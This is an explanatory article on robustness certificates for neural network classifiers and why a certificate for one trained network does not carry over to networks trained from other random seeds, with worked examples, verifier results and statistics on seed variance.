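# Robustness guarantees for neural networks trained from different random seeds: deterministic and probabilistic

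## What does a robustness certificate prove, and where does the random seed enter?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a trained neural network gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of a given input. Interest in such proofs grew after researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice can alter an image classifier's answer. Changes chosen to have this effect are called adversarial perturbations. Testing cannot rule them out, because even a tiny neighbourhood of an image contains more variants than anyone could run through the network.

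A robustness certificate is a proof about one network. The random seed is a number that fixes the random choices made during training, so repeating the training with the same architecture, data and code but a different seed produces a different network, which the original proof does not cover. A deterministic guarantee involves no probability and holds for a named network or for every network in a named set. A probabilistic guarantee over seeds means that a network drawn from the training procedure has some property with at least a given probability. Both kinds of guarantee start from what a certificate proves about a single network.

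### Scores, margins and local robustness

A classifier is a function $f(\cdot;\theta)$ that turns an input $x$, a list of numbers such as pixel values, into one score per class. The weights $\theta$ are the numbers that training sets. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, and the margin is the gap between that score and the next highest. For example, if the scores are 4, 2 and −1, the classifier predicts the first class with a margin of 2.

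Fix an input $x^*$ and a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$. The $\varepsilon$-ball around $x^*$ contains every $x$ with $\|x-x^*\|_p \le \varepsilon$, where $p$ names the way of measuring distance. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, follow common practice and use the $L_\infty$ norm, under which each pixel may move by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others. Local robustness at $x^*$ is the property

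$$\forall x:\ \|x-x^*\|_p\le\varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \arg\max_i f(x;\theta)_i=\arg\max_i f(x^*;\theta)_i .$$

Verification programs work with an equivalent form. Let $y^*$ be the label at $x^*$, and track how far its score stays ahead of the others as $x$ moves around the ball:

$$m(x)=f(x;\theta)_{y^*}-\max_{i\neq y^*}f(x;\theta)_i .$$

At $x^*$, this quantity is the margin. If its minimum over the ball is positive, no input in the ball changes the label (ties aside). Proving robustness means proving a positive lower bound on that minimum.

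Local robustness does not require correct labels. For example, a network that labels every input "three" is locally robust everywhere. Many papers therefore report certified accuracy, which counts a tested input only if it has a proof and its label is correct. The certified fraction counts every tested input with a proof, whether or not the label is correct. Neither figure covers inputs outside the tested balls.

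### How a verifier finds the proof

A verifier is a program that takes one network, one input and one radius, and either proves the property, refutes it with a counterexample, or runs out of time. Most verifiers search for a counterexample first, because that takes little compute. They start somewhere in the ball and repeatedly step in the direction that lowers $m(x)$. If the search fails, they use bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer.

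A network small enough to verify by hand shows both the method and its weakness. It has one input $x$, two hidden units and two classes, A and B. The hidden units apply the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2),\qquad s_A=2h_1+2,\qquad s_B=h_2 .$$

At $x^*=4$ the hidden values are $h_1=1$ and $h_2=2$, the scores are 4 and 2, and the label is A with margin 2. If $\varepsilon=4$, then $x$ runs from 0 to 8. We need to bound the margin $m(x)=2+2h_1-h_2$ over this range.

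*Intervals.* Over this range, $x-3$ lies in $[-3,5]$, so $h_1$ lies in $[0,5]$. Similarly, $x-2$ lies in $[-2,6]$, so $h_2$ lies in $[0,6]$. The worst combination, $h_1=0$ with $h_2=6$, gives $m\ge 2-6=-4$, which proves nothing. This combination never occurs, because $h_2$ reaches 6 only at $x=8$, where $h_1=5$. The bound is loose because it treats the two units separately, although both depend on the same $x$.

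*Straight lines.* Linear bound propagation keeps the dependence by trapping each unit between straight lines in $x$. On this range $h_2\le 0.75x$, the line that joins the two ends of its graph. Any line through the kink of a ReLU with slope between 0 and 1 stays below it, so $h_1\ge 0.375(x-3)$. Substituting,

$$m(x)\ \ge\ 2+0.75(x-3)-0.75x\ =\ -0.25 .$$

The bound has risen from −4 to −0.25, and no other slope for the first unit improves on it. It is still negative.

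We can split the range into two cases at $x=3$, where the first unit switches on. For $x\le 3$, the first unit is zero and the second is at most 1, so $m\ge 2-1=1$. For $x\ge 3$, both units are on, so $m(x)=2+2(x-3)-(x-2)=x-2\ge 1$. Both bounds are positive, so the label is A on the whole interval. The certificate is complete, and the minimum of $m$ is exactly 1, at $x=3$.

A program that had stopped after the straight lines would have answered "unknown" about a robust network, which makes it an incomplete verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if it declares robustness only when it holds, and complete if it declares robustness whenever it holds. Splitting into cases, known as branch and bound, makes a verifier complete, but $k$ units that might be either on or off give up to $2^k$ cases. The decision problem is NP-complete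 for the most popular architectures and properties (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*), so nobody expects a method that is fast in every instance.

The field's annual competition shows how much the splitting matters in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the leading tools still combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors (GPUs). The winner, α,β-CROWN, also tunes the slopes of its lines by gradient ascent, the step that produced 0.375 above. Another entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately plain program that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but does not split cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples and proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 and proved 1,982.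 SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so the missing case splits may not account for the whole gap, but finding counterexamples is clearly easier than proving properties.

A certified fraction is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and it depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. For one benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All six had been trained with methods meant to make them certifiable, but 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks still timed out. The two networks for the CIFAR-10 image set at $\varepsilon=2/255$ differ mainly in width. The narrower one has a certified accuracy of 66.04% with 6.58% of its tasks undecided, so its true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. The wider one has a certified accuracy of 60.28% with 14.33% undecided, which gives a range of 60.28% to 74.61%.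 The wider network could therefore be the more robust of the two, despite its lower certified accuracy. The same holds for networks that differ only in their seed.

### Rounding can undo a nominal proof

The hand calculation used exact arithmetic. Computers keep a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In double precision, evaluated from left to right, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ gives 0 and $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ gives 1. Manino and colleagues show that rounding also affects functions used inside networks. The SoftSign function $x/(|x|+1)$ never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when the input rises from 15 to about 15.000003. A proof about $f$ over the real numbers is therefore about an idealised function, which differs slightly from the one the program computes.

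Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found concrete cases in which that gap led two verifiers to certify robustness that did not hold. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can bound the exact function correctly and still fail to bound the deployed one. They built networks whose behaviour changes with the deployment environment, and every verifier they tested missed the change. These adversarial constructions show what an attacker could do, but they give little evidence of how often rounding invalidates a certificate for a network that nobody has tampered with. For such a network, the proofs at risk are presumably those whose lower bound is barely above zero.

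Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that rounding could make the same counterexample violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They published two sets of scores, one with no tolerance and one with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. Under the stricter 2026 rules, a counterexample counts against a rival's proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance in a fixed software environment. The scores do not show how many proofs were false, because the organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance and can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

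Manino and colleagues ran eight verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. The verdicts were correct in 11% of cases and incorrect in 3%, and the rest were inconclusive. These verifiers were general-purpose checkers of C programs, designed to analyze floating-point code directly, so the 3% is not an error rate for α,β-CROWN or its competitors. The results do suggest that the obvious remedy, verifying the actual code, is not yet available for networks of useful size.

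### What the seed fixes and what it leaves open

Everything so far took $\theta$ as given. Training produces it by starting from some set of weights and adjusting them many thousands of times, and the seed feeds a random number generator that the procedure consults along the way. In a typical run it determines:

- the initial weights;
- the order in which the training examples arrive, and so which of them share a batch (the small group of examples behind each adjustment);
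- dropout, if the procedure uses it, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step;
- data augmentation, the random alteration of training examples. Le and Cao, for instance, rotate their training images by up to 10 degrees.

The seed can also affect how long training lasts. Le and Cao stop each run once test accuracy reaches a threshold (99.4% on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits), and some runs may take longer to reach it than others.

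Two training runs with the same seed can end in different weights. A GPU adds up long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary between runs, which can change the final digit of the result. Szász and colleagues discuss this for networks in use, where hardware, number format and software optimisations all affect the output. Training involves the same kind of sums, and each step starts from the result of the last, so a small difference can grow over thousands of steps. Software settings that force a fixed order of operations remove much of this variation on a single machine, but a change of hardware or library version can bring it back. A study that reports "ten seeds" has therefore varied the random choices in the list above and, unless the researchers controlled for it, some arithmetic noise as well.

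A compact notation for all this comes from Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, who needed it for groups of networks that vote and may abstain. They treat the whole training procedure as a pipeline $\mathcal{P}$, a function that takes a random state $S$ and returns a network $\mathcal{P}(S)$. The random state comes from a distribution $\mathcal{S}$, and running the pipeline turns this into a distribution over networks. For any set $A$ of networks, say those that are locally robust at $x^*$ with radius $\varepsilon$, the probability that training delivers a member of $A$ is

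$$\Pr_{S\sim\mathcal{S}}\big[\mathcal{P}(S)\in A\big].$$

Black and colleagues let $S$ hold everything the pipeline needs, including the architecture and the training set, and their experiments vary either the initial weights or a single training example. For questions about seeds, it is cleaner to put the architecture, data, optimiser and stopping rule into $\mathcal{P}$ and leave in $S$ only what changes between repetitions. If only a 32-bit seed changes, the distribution covers at most $2^{32}$ networks, about 4.3 billion, which is too many to train in practice.

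Let $\theta_S$ be the weights of $\mathcal{P}(S)$. A certificate for that network is a statement about $f(\cdot;\theta_S)$, so it depends on the random state $S$ only through the weights. A verifier can establish it from the weights, the input $x^*$, the norm and the radius. The hand proof above, for example, used only constants such as the 3 and the 2 inside the hidden units, and it would be the same however those constants were produced.

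## Why does a certificate for one network not cover another trained from a different seed?

A different seed leads to different weights, and training does not force the resulting networks to behave alike near a given input. The training loss, the number that training is meant to lower, depends mainly on the network's scores at the training examples, so its scores between those examples are only loosely constrained.

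### Two networks with the same loss

The network in the hand proof had the margin $2+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ in favour of class A. This never fell below 1 between 0 and 8, which certified label A at $x^*=4$ with $\varepsilon=4$. Suppose that another seed had led to these weights instead (an invented example, not the result of a training run):

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad s_A=4h_1+2,\qquad s_B=3h_2 .$$

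| Input $x$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of A, first network | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Lead of A, second network | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The two networks have the same margin at every $x$ outside the interval from 0 to 3. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for two classes, depends only on the difference between the scores, so both networks have exactly the same loss if no training example falls inside that interval. But the second network answers B between 2/3 and 2, so it is not robust at $x^*=4$ with $\varepsilon=4$. The first network's proof fails for the second network in its first case, which relied on the first unit staying at zero and the second unit being at most 1 for all $x\le 3$. In the second network, these units reach 2 and 3.

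Many pipelines add a penalty on large weights, which would favour the first network here. Such penalties narrow the choice of function but generally do not determine it. The gaps between training examples are also much larger in practice than in one dimension. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the $\varepsilon$-ball around a test image will usually contain no training example.

This problem is an instance of underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues describe in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A pipeline is underspecified if several different networks meet the developer's criteria, such as low loss and high test accuracy, equally well. Any property outside those criteria, often including local robustness, can then change with the seed. Black and colleagues cite this work to explain their own measurements. They suggest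 that a deep network may have many minima with equal loss, some of which produce their predictions for different reasons.

Their measurements show that networks with nearly equal accuracy can disagree on many individual inputs. For each of several data sets, they trained 500 networks that differed only in their initial weights. On a Taiwanese credit data set, the mean accuracy was 82.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. When they compared 24 of these networks, 8.2% of the test points did not get the same label from all 24. On German Credit, a data set of only 800 examples, the figure was 57%. These shares grow with the number of networks compared, so they overstate how often two particular networks disagree.

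If the two networks assign different labels to $x^*$, the first network's certificate does not carry over to the second. The second network may still be locally robust at $x^*$, because local robustness is defined by each network's own label, but it would consistently give a different label from the first network.

### Equal labels with different gradients

Even if two networks gave the same label to every possible input, a proof of robustness for one could fail for the other. Their true robustness would be identical, because local robustness depends only on labels, but a proof uses the scores and how quickly they change. The gradient of a score lists its rate of change with respect to each input number, and labels provide very little information about it.

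Black and colleagues prove this for two classes. Let the sign of a score $h(x)$ give the label. Let $g$ be any unrelated function of the input that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable, and choose any width $w>0$. Then there is another score $\hat h$ such that

$$\operatorname{sign}\hat h(x)=\operatorname{sign}h(x)\quad\text{for every }x,$$

$$\nabla\hat h(x)=\nabla g(x)\quad\text{for every }x\text{ more than }w/2\text{ from any input with the other label.}$$

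The proof constructs $\hat h$ from $g$. It divides the input space into regions on which $h$ gives a single label. Since $g$ is bounded, adding a large enough constant makes it positive throughout a positive region, and subtracting one makes it negative throughout a negative region. Adding or subtracting a constant does not change the gradient, so $\hat h$ has the same gradient as $g$ except in a thin strip along each boundary, where $\hat h$ has to cross zero.

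For example, take $h(x)=x$ and $g(x)=\sin(50x)$. The construction gives $\hat h(x)=\sin(50x)+2$ to the right of the strip around zero and $\sin(50x)-2$ to the left of it. Both scores change sign only at zero, so at $x=1$ both classifiers are robust up to a distance of 1. But $h$ has slope 1 everywhere, while the slope of $\hat h$ varies between −50 and 50, so a verifier that relies on a bound on the slope would certify a much smaller distance for $\hat h$.

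The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. Black and colleagues trained networks from different seeds and compared their gradients at the same test points. On the German Credit data set, two networks shared on average only 1.35 of their five most influential features. On Adult, a data set about income, they shared more than four. Changing the seed can therefore produce very different gradients, but how different depends heavily on the data.

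### Margins and certified radii

The simplest certificate uses the margin $m(x^*)$ at an input $x^*$ and a Lipschitz constant $L$, which bounds how much the margin can change per unit of input distance. The margin stays positive at every input closer to $x^*$ than $m(x^*)/L$, so this quotient is a certified radius.

Consider two networks from different seeds that both label $x^*$ correctly, the first with a margin of 2.0 and the second with a margin of 0.6. In both, the margin changes by at most 4 per unit of distance. The certified radii are

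$$\frac{2.0}{4}=0.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.6}{4}=0.15 .$$

At $\varepsilon=0.3$ the margin can fall by up to 1.2. The first network keeps a margin of at least 0.8, so its label cannot change. The second network's lower bound is −0.6, which does not rule out a change of label. Both networks count as correct at $x^*$ when accuracy is measured, but only the first has a certificate.

The second network might still be robust at 0.3, because 4 is a worst-case rate and the network's margin may never fall that fast. A more precise verifier could check this, but it would need the second network's weights.

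Training pushes margins up because a larger margin lowers the loss. For two classes, the cross-entropy of a correctly labelled example is about 0.44 at a margin of 0.6 and 0.13 at a margin of 2.0. But the loss is an average over all training examples, so a large margin on one example can offset a small margin on another, and test inputs are not included in the average. The seed can also change the rate at which the margin varies with the input. With a margin of 2.0 and a rate of 10, the certified radius would be only 0.2. Some architectures cap the rate for every seed, but the margin still depends on training.

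### When a certificate does transfer

A certificate for one network does cover another if their scores are close enough over the whole ball. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the two networks, and let $y$ be the label that $f_1$ gives at $x^*$. Suppose that $f_1$ keeps a margin of at least $m$ over the ball, and that no score of $f_2$ differs from the matching score of $f_1$ by more than $\eta$ anywhere in the ball. In the worst case, the score of $y$ drops by $\eta$ while the score of a rival class $i$ rises by $\eta$. So for every $x$ in the ball,

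$$f_2(x)_y-f_2(x)_i\ \ge\ \big(f_1(x)_y-\eta\big)-\big(f_1(x)_i+\eta\big)\ \ge\ m-2\eta .$$

If $2\eta<m$, the right-hand side is positive for every rival class, so $f_2$ gives label $y$ throughout the ball and is robust. Checking this condition requires the value of $m$, so a certificate that records only the verdict "robust" is not enough.

The pair with margins 2.0 and 0.6 fails this test. At $\varepsilon=0.3$ the first network is guaranteed a margin of at least 0.8, so $\eta$ would have to be below 0.4. But the two margins differ by 1.4 at $x^*$, so at least one score differs between the networks by 0.7 or more.

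A second network that fails the test may still be robust. The test can fail even where both networks assign the same labels, because adding the same amount to every score changes $\eta$ but not the label. In the one-input example at $x=8$, the first network has scores of 12 and 6 and the second has scores of 30 and 24. Both have a margin of 6, although $\eta$ is at least 18. A better test compares the leads of $y$ over each rival class instead of the raw scores. If no lead shrinks by $m$ or more from the first network to the second anywhere in the ball, the certificate transfers. A common shift does not affect this test, but it still requires a bound on the difference over infinitely many inputs.

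### Bounding the difference between two networks

Bounding each network's scores separately and subtracting gives a very imprecise bound on $\eta$, because it ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. For example, take $f_1(x)=2.1x$ and $f_2(x)=2x$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. The separate ranges are $[-2.1,2.1]$ and $[-2,2]$, so subtracting them allows a difference of up to 4.1. The true difference is $0.1x$, which is at most 0.1 in magnitude.

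Differential verification avoids this by following the difference itself through both networks, layer by layer. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, introduced a tool that pairs each unit in one network with the unit in the same position in the other. If the paired units have values $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the connections leaving them have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, then

$$w_1u_1-w_2u_2=w_1(u_1-u_2)+(w_1-w_2)\,u_2 .$$

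The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference caused by the two networks' different weights. A ReLU never enlarges the gap between two values, so any growth comes from these weighted sums.

This identity holds for any two networks of the same shape, but it gives tight bounds mainly when $w_1-w_2$ is small. With weights of 2.1 and 2, the bound on the difference is 0.1. If the second weight were −2, the bound would be 4.1, no better than subtracting the separate ranges. Two independently trained networks start from unrelated weights, and there is no reason to expect their final weights to be similar. Even two networks that compute the same function can have their hidden units in a different order, in which case the tool would pair units that compute unrelated features.

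The published tests compare closely related networks. Paulsen and colleagues compared 49 networks with copies whose weights they had rounded from 32 to 16 bits. Their tool proved the required bound for 745 of 842 properties, and none of the other tools proved more than 413. On the largest digit classifier, with four layers of 1,024 units, it succeeded for only 22 of 100 images when every pixel could change by three grey levels, even though the two networks differed only by rounding.

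Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, applied the approach to larger changes. They pruned networks by removing some of the units or weights, and in many cases then trained the smaller network further. On a set of retrained digit classifiers, their tool VeryDiff proved that no score moved by more than 1 in 484 of 3,200 queries. It proved only 106 without tracking the difference between the networks. The method still helps after some retraining, but VeryDiff found counterexamples for another 310 queries and left about three quarters of the 3,200 undecided.

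Small score differences do not guarantee equal labels, because the first network's top two classes may be almost tied. Teuber and colleagues therefore also tried to prove directly that two networks give the same label throughout a region, a problem they show to be coNP-complete. Tracking the difference between the networks did not help on the retrained digit classifiers, where it led to 1,401 proofs, against 1,433 without it. This is because, as in the $2\eta$ condition, any difference may change the label if the first network's margin can be zero.

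The method became useful again once it required the first network to be confident. Networks usually convert their scores into confidences with the softmax function. A confidence of $\delta$ then implies a margin of at least $\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$, which is about 2.2 at 90% confidence. By the $2\eta$ condition, the copy must therefore agree wherever its scores differ from the first network's by less than 1.09.

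Teuber and colleagues tested this weaker property on small networks that classify particle jets at CERN. VeryDiff proved it for 77 of 1,600 queries and found counterexamples for 1,427. Many of these failures may reflect damage from pruning rather than ordinary retraining, because pruning cut the accuracy of some networks from about 75% to below 40%. In a separate test on rice-grain classifiers, tracking the difference sped up proofs by a median factor of more than 100 when the weights had changed little, but the speedup shrank as the weight difference grew.

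Both studies compare networks only with modified copies of themselves, so neither measures how the tools perform on networks trained from different seeds. The weight term suggests that the tools would gain little on such networks. More fundamentally, if the differences are large, bounding $\eta$ requires good bounds on the second network's scores over the ball. A verifier that has those bounds can check the second network's margin directly, without using the first network.

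### Reusing parts of a proof

Another approach is to reuse work from the first proof. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) does this with templates. A template is a region of values at a hidden layer for which the verifier has proved that the remaining layers always produce the right label.

Given a modified copy of the network, the tool FANC first adjusts the template and checks that the copy's later layers still map everything in it to the right label. It then propagates the input ball through the copy's early layers only. If the result lies inside the template, the proof is complete, and FANC can skip the later layers for that ball. If not, FANC continues to the output as an ordinary verifier would. This saves computation because one template can serve many input regions.

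FANC therefore runs fresh checks on the new network's weights in every proof instead of relying on the old certificate. Similarity between the networks affects only the speed. Ugare and colleagues state that this transfer "is not possible between any two arbitrary networks". They define suitable copies as networks with the same architecture whose values at every layer stay within a fixed relative distance of the original's on a chosen set of inputs.

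Even for quantised or pruned copies of the same network, reuse saves only a modest amount of verification time. For copies with quantised weights (stored at lower numerical precision), verification ran up to 4.1 times faster, with a median of 1.55. For pruned copies, the median was 1.48. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that naive reuse of templates can even make verification slower.

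A network trained from another seed would probably fall outside FANC's class of suitable copies. Its hidden units may represent different features, so a template built around the first network's hidden values would usually not contain the new network's values. FANC would then have to run the full verification anyway, after spending time on the template.

Other kinds of certificate have the same limitation. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, takes the most common label, and derives a robustness guarantee from the sampled answers. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) points out that this guarantee may no longer hold after quantisation or pruning. Both of those methods modify the certified network's weights, whereas training from a new seed doesn't start from those weights at all, so it is safest to run the verifier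 again on the new network.

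## How much does certified robustness vary between seeds?

Published standard deviations between seeds range from less than 0.1 to almost 29 percentage points, and the training method seems to account for much of that range. The largest figure comes from Le and Cao, who trained ordinary classifiers without trying to make them robust. Networks trained to be certifiable usually have a standard deviation below 1 point, although one group had a standard deviation of 2.5.

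### Ten seeds on two data sets

Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST and ten on Mars Frost, a data set from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for detecting frost in images of the Martian surface. To limit the computation needed for verification, they shrank the Mars images to the MNIST format of 28 by 28 grey pixels and used a small architecture, a four-layer ResNet (a network with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output). The networks for each data set differed only in their seed. Le and Cao then gave α,β-CROWN five minutes to prove local robustness at each of the first 100 test inputs, at several radii.

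| Data set | $\varepsilon$ | Mean certified fraction (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Correlation between test halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.311 |
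| Mars Frost | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 0.455 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.733 |

A standard deviation of 28.9 points is what we would expect if each network's certified fraction were picked uniformly at random between 0 and 100%. Le and Cao report a gap of 83 points between the best and worst MNIST networks. The accuracy of the same ten networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points.

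The reported robustness deviation on MNIST is 360 to 500 times the accuracy deviation. That ratio means little, because every training run stopped at a preset test accuracy (84% on Mars Frost), which held accuracy nearly constant.

The stopping rule may also have added to the spread in robustness, because seeds that needed longer training may have ended with larger margins.

Timeouts also lower the certified fraction, and Le and Cao do not report them separately, so readers cannot tell how much the networks differ in true robustness.

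Earlier research on seeds mostly measured accuracy. According to Le and Cao, *Torch.manual_seed(3407) Is All You Need* (Picard, 2021) reports the accuracies of image classifiers trained on ImageNet with 50 seeds. The standard deviation was 0.1 percentage points, and the best and worst differed by 0.5 points. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (Jordan, 2023) reports that seeds with above-average accuracy on one test set did no better than average on a second, with a correlation of only 0.031. Le and Cao's list of work on accuracy also includes a study of how seeds affect fine-tuned language models (Bui, Savova and Wang, 2025).

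### How much would remain with more test inputs?

A test on 100 inputs is small enough for chance to produce a visible spread. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a network from the pipeline receives a certificate at input $i$, and suppose that, across seeds, success at one input is unrelated to success at another. Over $n$ inputs with mean probability $\bar q$, the variance of the certified fraction is then

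$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(1-q_i)\ \le\ \frac{\bar q(1-\bar q)}{n}.$$

For $n=100$ this allows a standard deviation of at most 5 points. Five of the six Mars Frost standard deviations lie between 4.9 and 6.3 points, so independent outcomes could nearly account for them. But independent outcomes could not account for the sixth, which is 11.8 points at $\varepsilon=0.0009$, or for any of the MNIST results.

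The correlations in the last column provide a second check. Le and Cao split the 100 inputs into two halves and correlated the networks' proof counts on one half with their counts on the other. If outcomes were independent, the expected correlation would be zero. On MNIST the observed correlation was at least 0.966, so some networks really are much easier to certify than others, and testing more inputs would not remove the difference. Jordan found the opposite for accuracy.

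On Mars Frost the correlation fell as low as 0.311, and Le and Cao conclude that a "lucky" seed may not stay lucky on new data. But an estimate from ten networks is very imprecise, and the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.40 to 0.79. Using only fifty inputs per half also adds a lot of noise, which lowers the correlation even if the networks differ consistently.

If both halves have the same variance, a correlation of 0.311 and an overall deviation of 5.9 points imply that about 4.1 points of deviation are common to both halves. With 1,000 inputs per half, the same networks would then show a correlation of about 0.90. The weak correlation is therefore compatible with modest but stable differences between seeds.

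### Why the spread is largest near 50%

A certified fraction depends on the chosen $\varepsilon$, because it counts the inputs that have a proof at that radius. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, define a critical $\varepsilon$ for each input as the largest radius within which the network provably keeps the correct label. The certified accuracy at any radius is the share of inputs whose critical $\varepsilon$ is at least that large.

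Bosman and colleagues estimated critical values for 12 ordinarily trained, fully connected MNIST networks. For each correctly classified image among the first 100 training and first 100 test images, they searched a grid of 200 radii, with a limit of one hour per query. In 61 of 2,301 searches, a timeout or memory error left a gap, and they kept the lower value. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve.

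Suppose that a network's critical values have median $M$ and that their logarithms have standard deviation $\tau$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the certified fraction is

$$C(\varepsilon)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln M-\ln\varepsilon}{\tau}\right).$$

If the median $M$ equals $\varepsilon$, half the inputs have a certificate. With $\tau=0.15$, for example, the fraction rises to $\Phi(\ln 1.1/0.15)\approx 74\%$ for another seed whose median is 10% higher. If the fraction starts at 95%, the same 10% increase raises it only to 99%. The spread between seeds is largest when the fraction is near 50%, because the most inputs then lie close to the cut-off.

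This model can be fitted roughly to the MNIST results. Let $\ln M$ also follow a bell curve between seeds, with standard deviation $\sigma$ and mean $\mu$. Averaging over seeds gives

$$\bar C(\varepsilon)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\ln\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

The three MNIST means imply a denominator of about 0.17. A deviation of 28.9 points near the middle requires $\sigma$ and $\tau$ to be about equal, so each is about 0.12. With these values, the model predicts deviations of 21 points at $\varepsilon=0.006$ and 23 points at $\varepsilon=0.008$, compared with the 22.3 and 20.5 that Le and Cao measured. If the model is roughly right, the median critical $\varepsilon$ varies between seeds by only about 12%, and the cut-off turns this into a deviation of 29 points.

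Mars Frost looks different because its certified fraction falls much more slowly, from 77.3% to 39.1% as $\varepsilon$ triples. The corresponding denominator is about 1.1, so a 12% change in the median moves the certified fraction by only about 4 points, close to the 4.1 points estimated from the two halves at $\varepsilon=0.0006$. The seed may therefore affect the critical radii about as much on both data sets, although the model does not explain the jump at $\varepsilon=0.0009$.

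The log-normal shape is an assumption here. Bosman and colleagues found that most of their adversarially trained networks did not follow it, and that their convolutional networks generally did not either, regardless of training method. But the steepness argument does not require a log-normal distribution, since it holds whenever many critical values lie close to the chosen radius.

Reporting each network's median critical $\varepsilon$, or the whole distribution, would avoid much of this dependence on the radius. It would also show when two networks change rank. In one comparison by Bosman and colleagues, the network relu_4_1024 had a robust accuracy of 93% at $\varepsilon=0.012$, and the network net had 100%. At $\varepsilon=0.04$, relu_4_1024 had 66% and net had 49%.

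Two networks with the same certified fraction may have certificates for different inputs. Between pairs of the 12 networks, the rank correlation of critical values on test images averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. These networks differ in architecture, so the correlation between seeds of a single pipeline may well be higher. Le and Cao report only totals, so we can't calculate the overlap between seeds from their results.

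### Networks trained to be robust

Le and Cao argue that variation between seeds casts doubt on reported progress in certified robustness. They took the largest improvement from each of 11 papers published between 2019 and 2026, none of which, by their account, reports confidence intervals. The two largest improvements were 9.85 and 8.5 points. They then used a chi-square test to ask whether the true deviation between seeds exceeds these values. For a sample deviation $s$ from $n$ networks and a reference value $\sigma_0$, the test statistic is $(n-1)s^2/\sigma_0^2$. On MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.007$ this gives

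$$\frac{9\times 28.9^2}{9.85^2}\approx 77.5,$$

with a p-value of $5.5\times10^{-13}$. For Mars Frost, the p-value is 0.171 against 9.85 points and 0.0456 against 8.5 points.

The MNIST result is clear, but the Mars Frost result is fragile. Its deviation of 11.8 points is the largest among the six radii, and a standard correction for choosing among them would require a p-value below about 0.008. At the other five radii, the deviation is smaller than five of the 11 published improvements.

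A more serious problem is that the 11 papers concern networks trained or built for robustness, while Le and Cao measured ordinary ones. Ordinary training leaves robustness underspecified, whereas certified training includes in the loss a bound on the worst case within each $\varepsilon$-ball. Many certified training methods use interval bound propagation (IBP), the interval arithmetic from the first step of the hand proof.

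Le and Cao knew of no similar work on seeds and certified robustness, but *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) had reported IBP training with ten seeds. The experiment used a fully connected network and a convolutional network on both MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, all at $\varepsilon=0.3$.

| Data set and network | Mean certified (%) | Lowest to highest (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
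|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 70.7 | 65.0 to 74.0 | 2.45 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 86.1 | 85.0 to 86.8 | 0.56 |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 41.5 | 38.8 to 45.0 | 1.82 |
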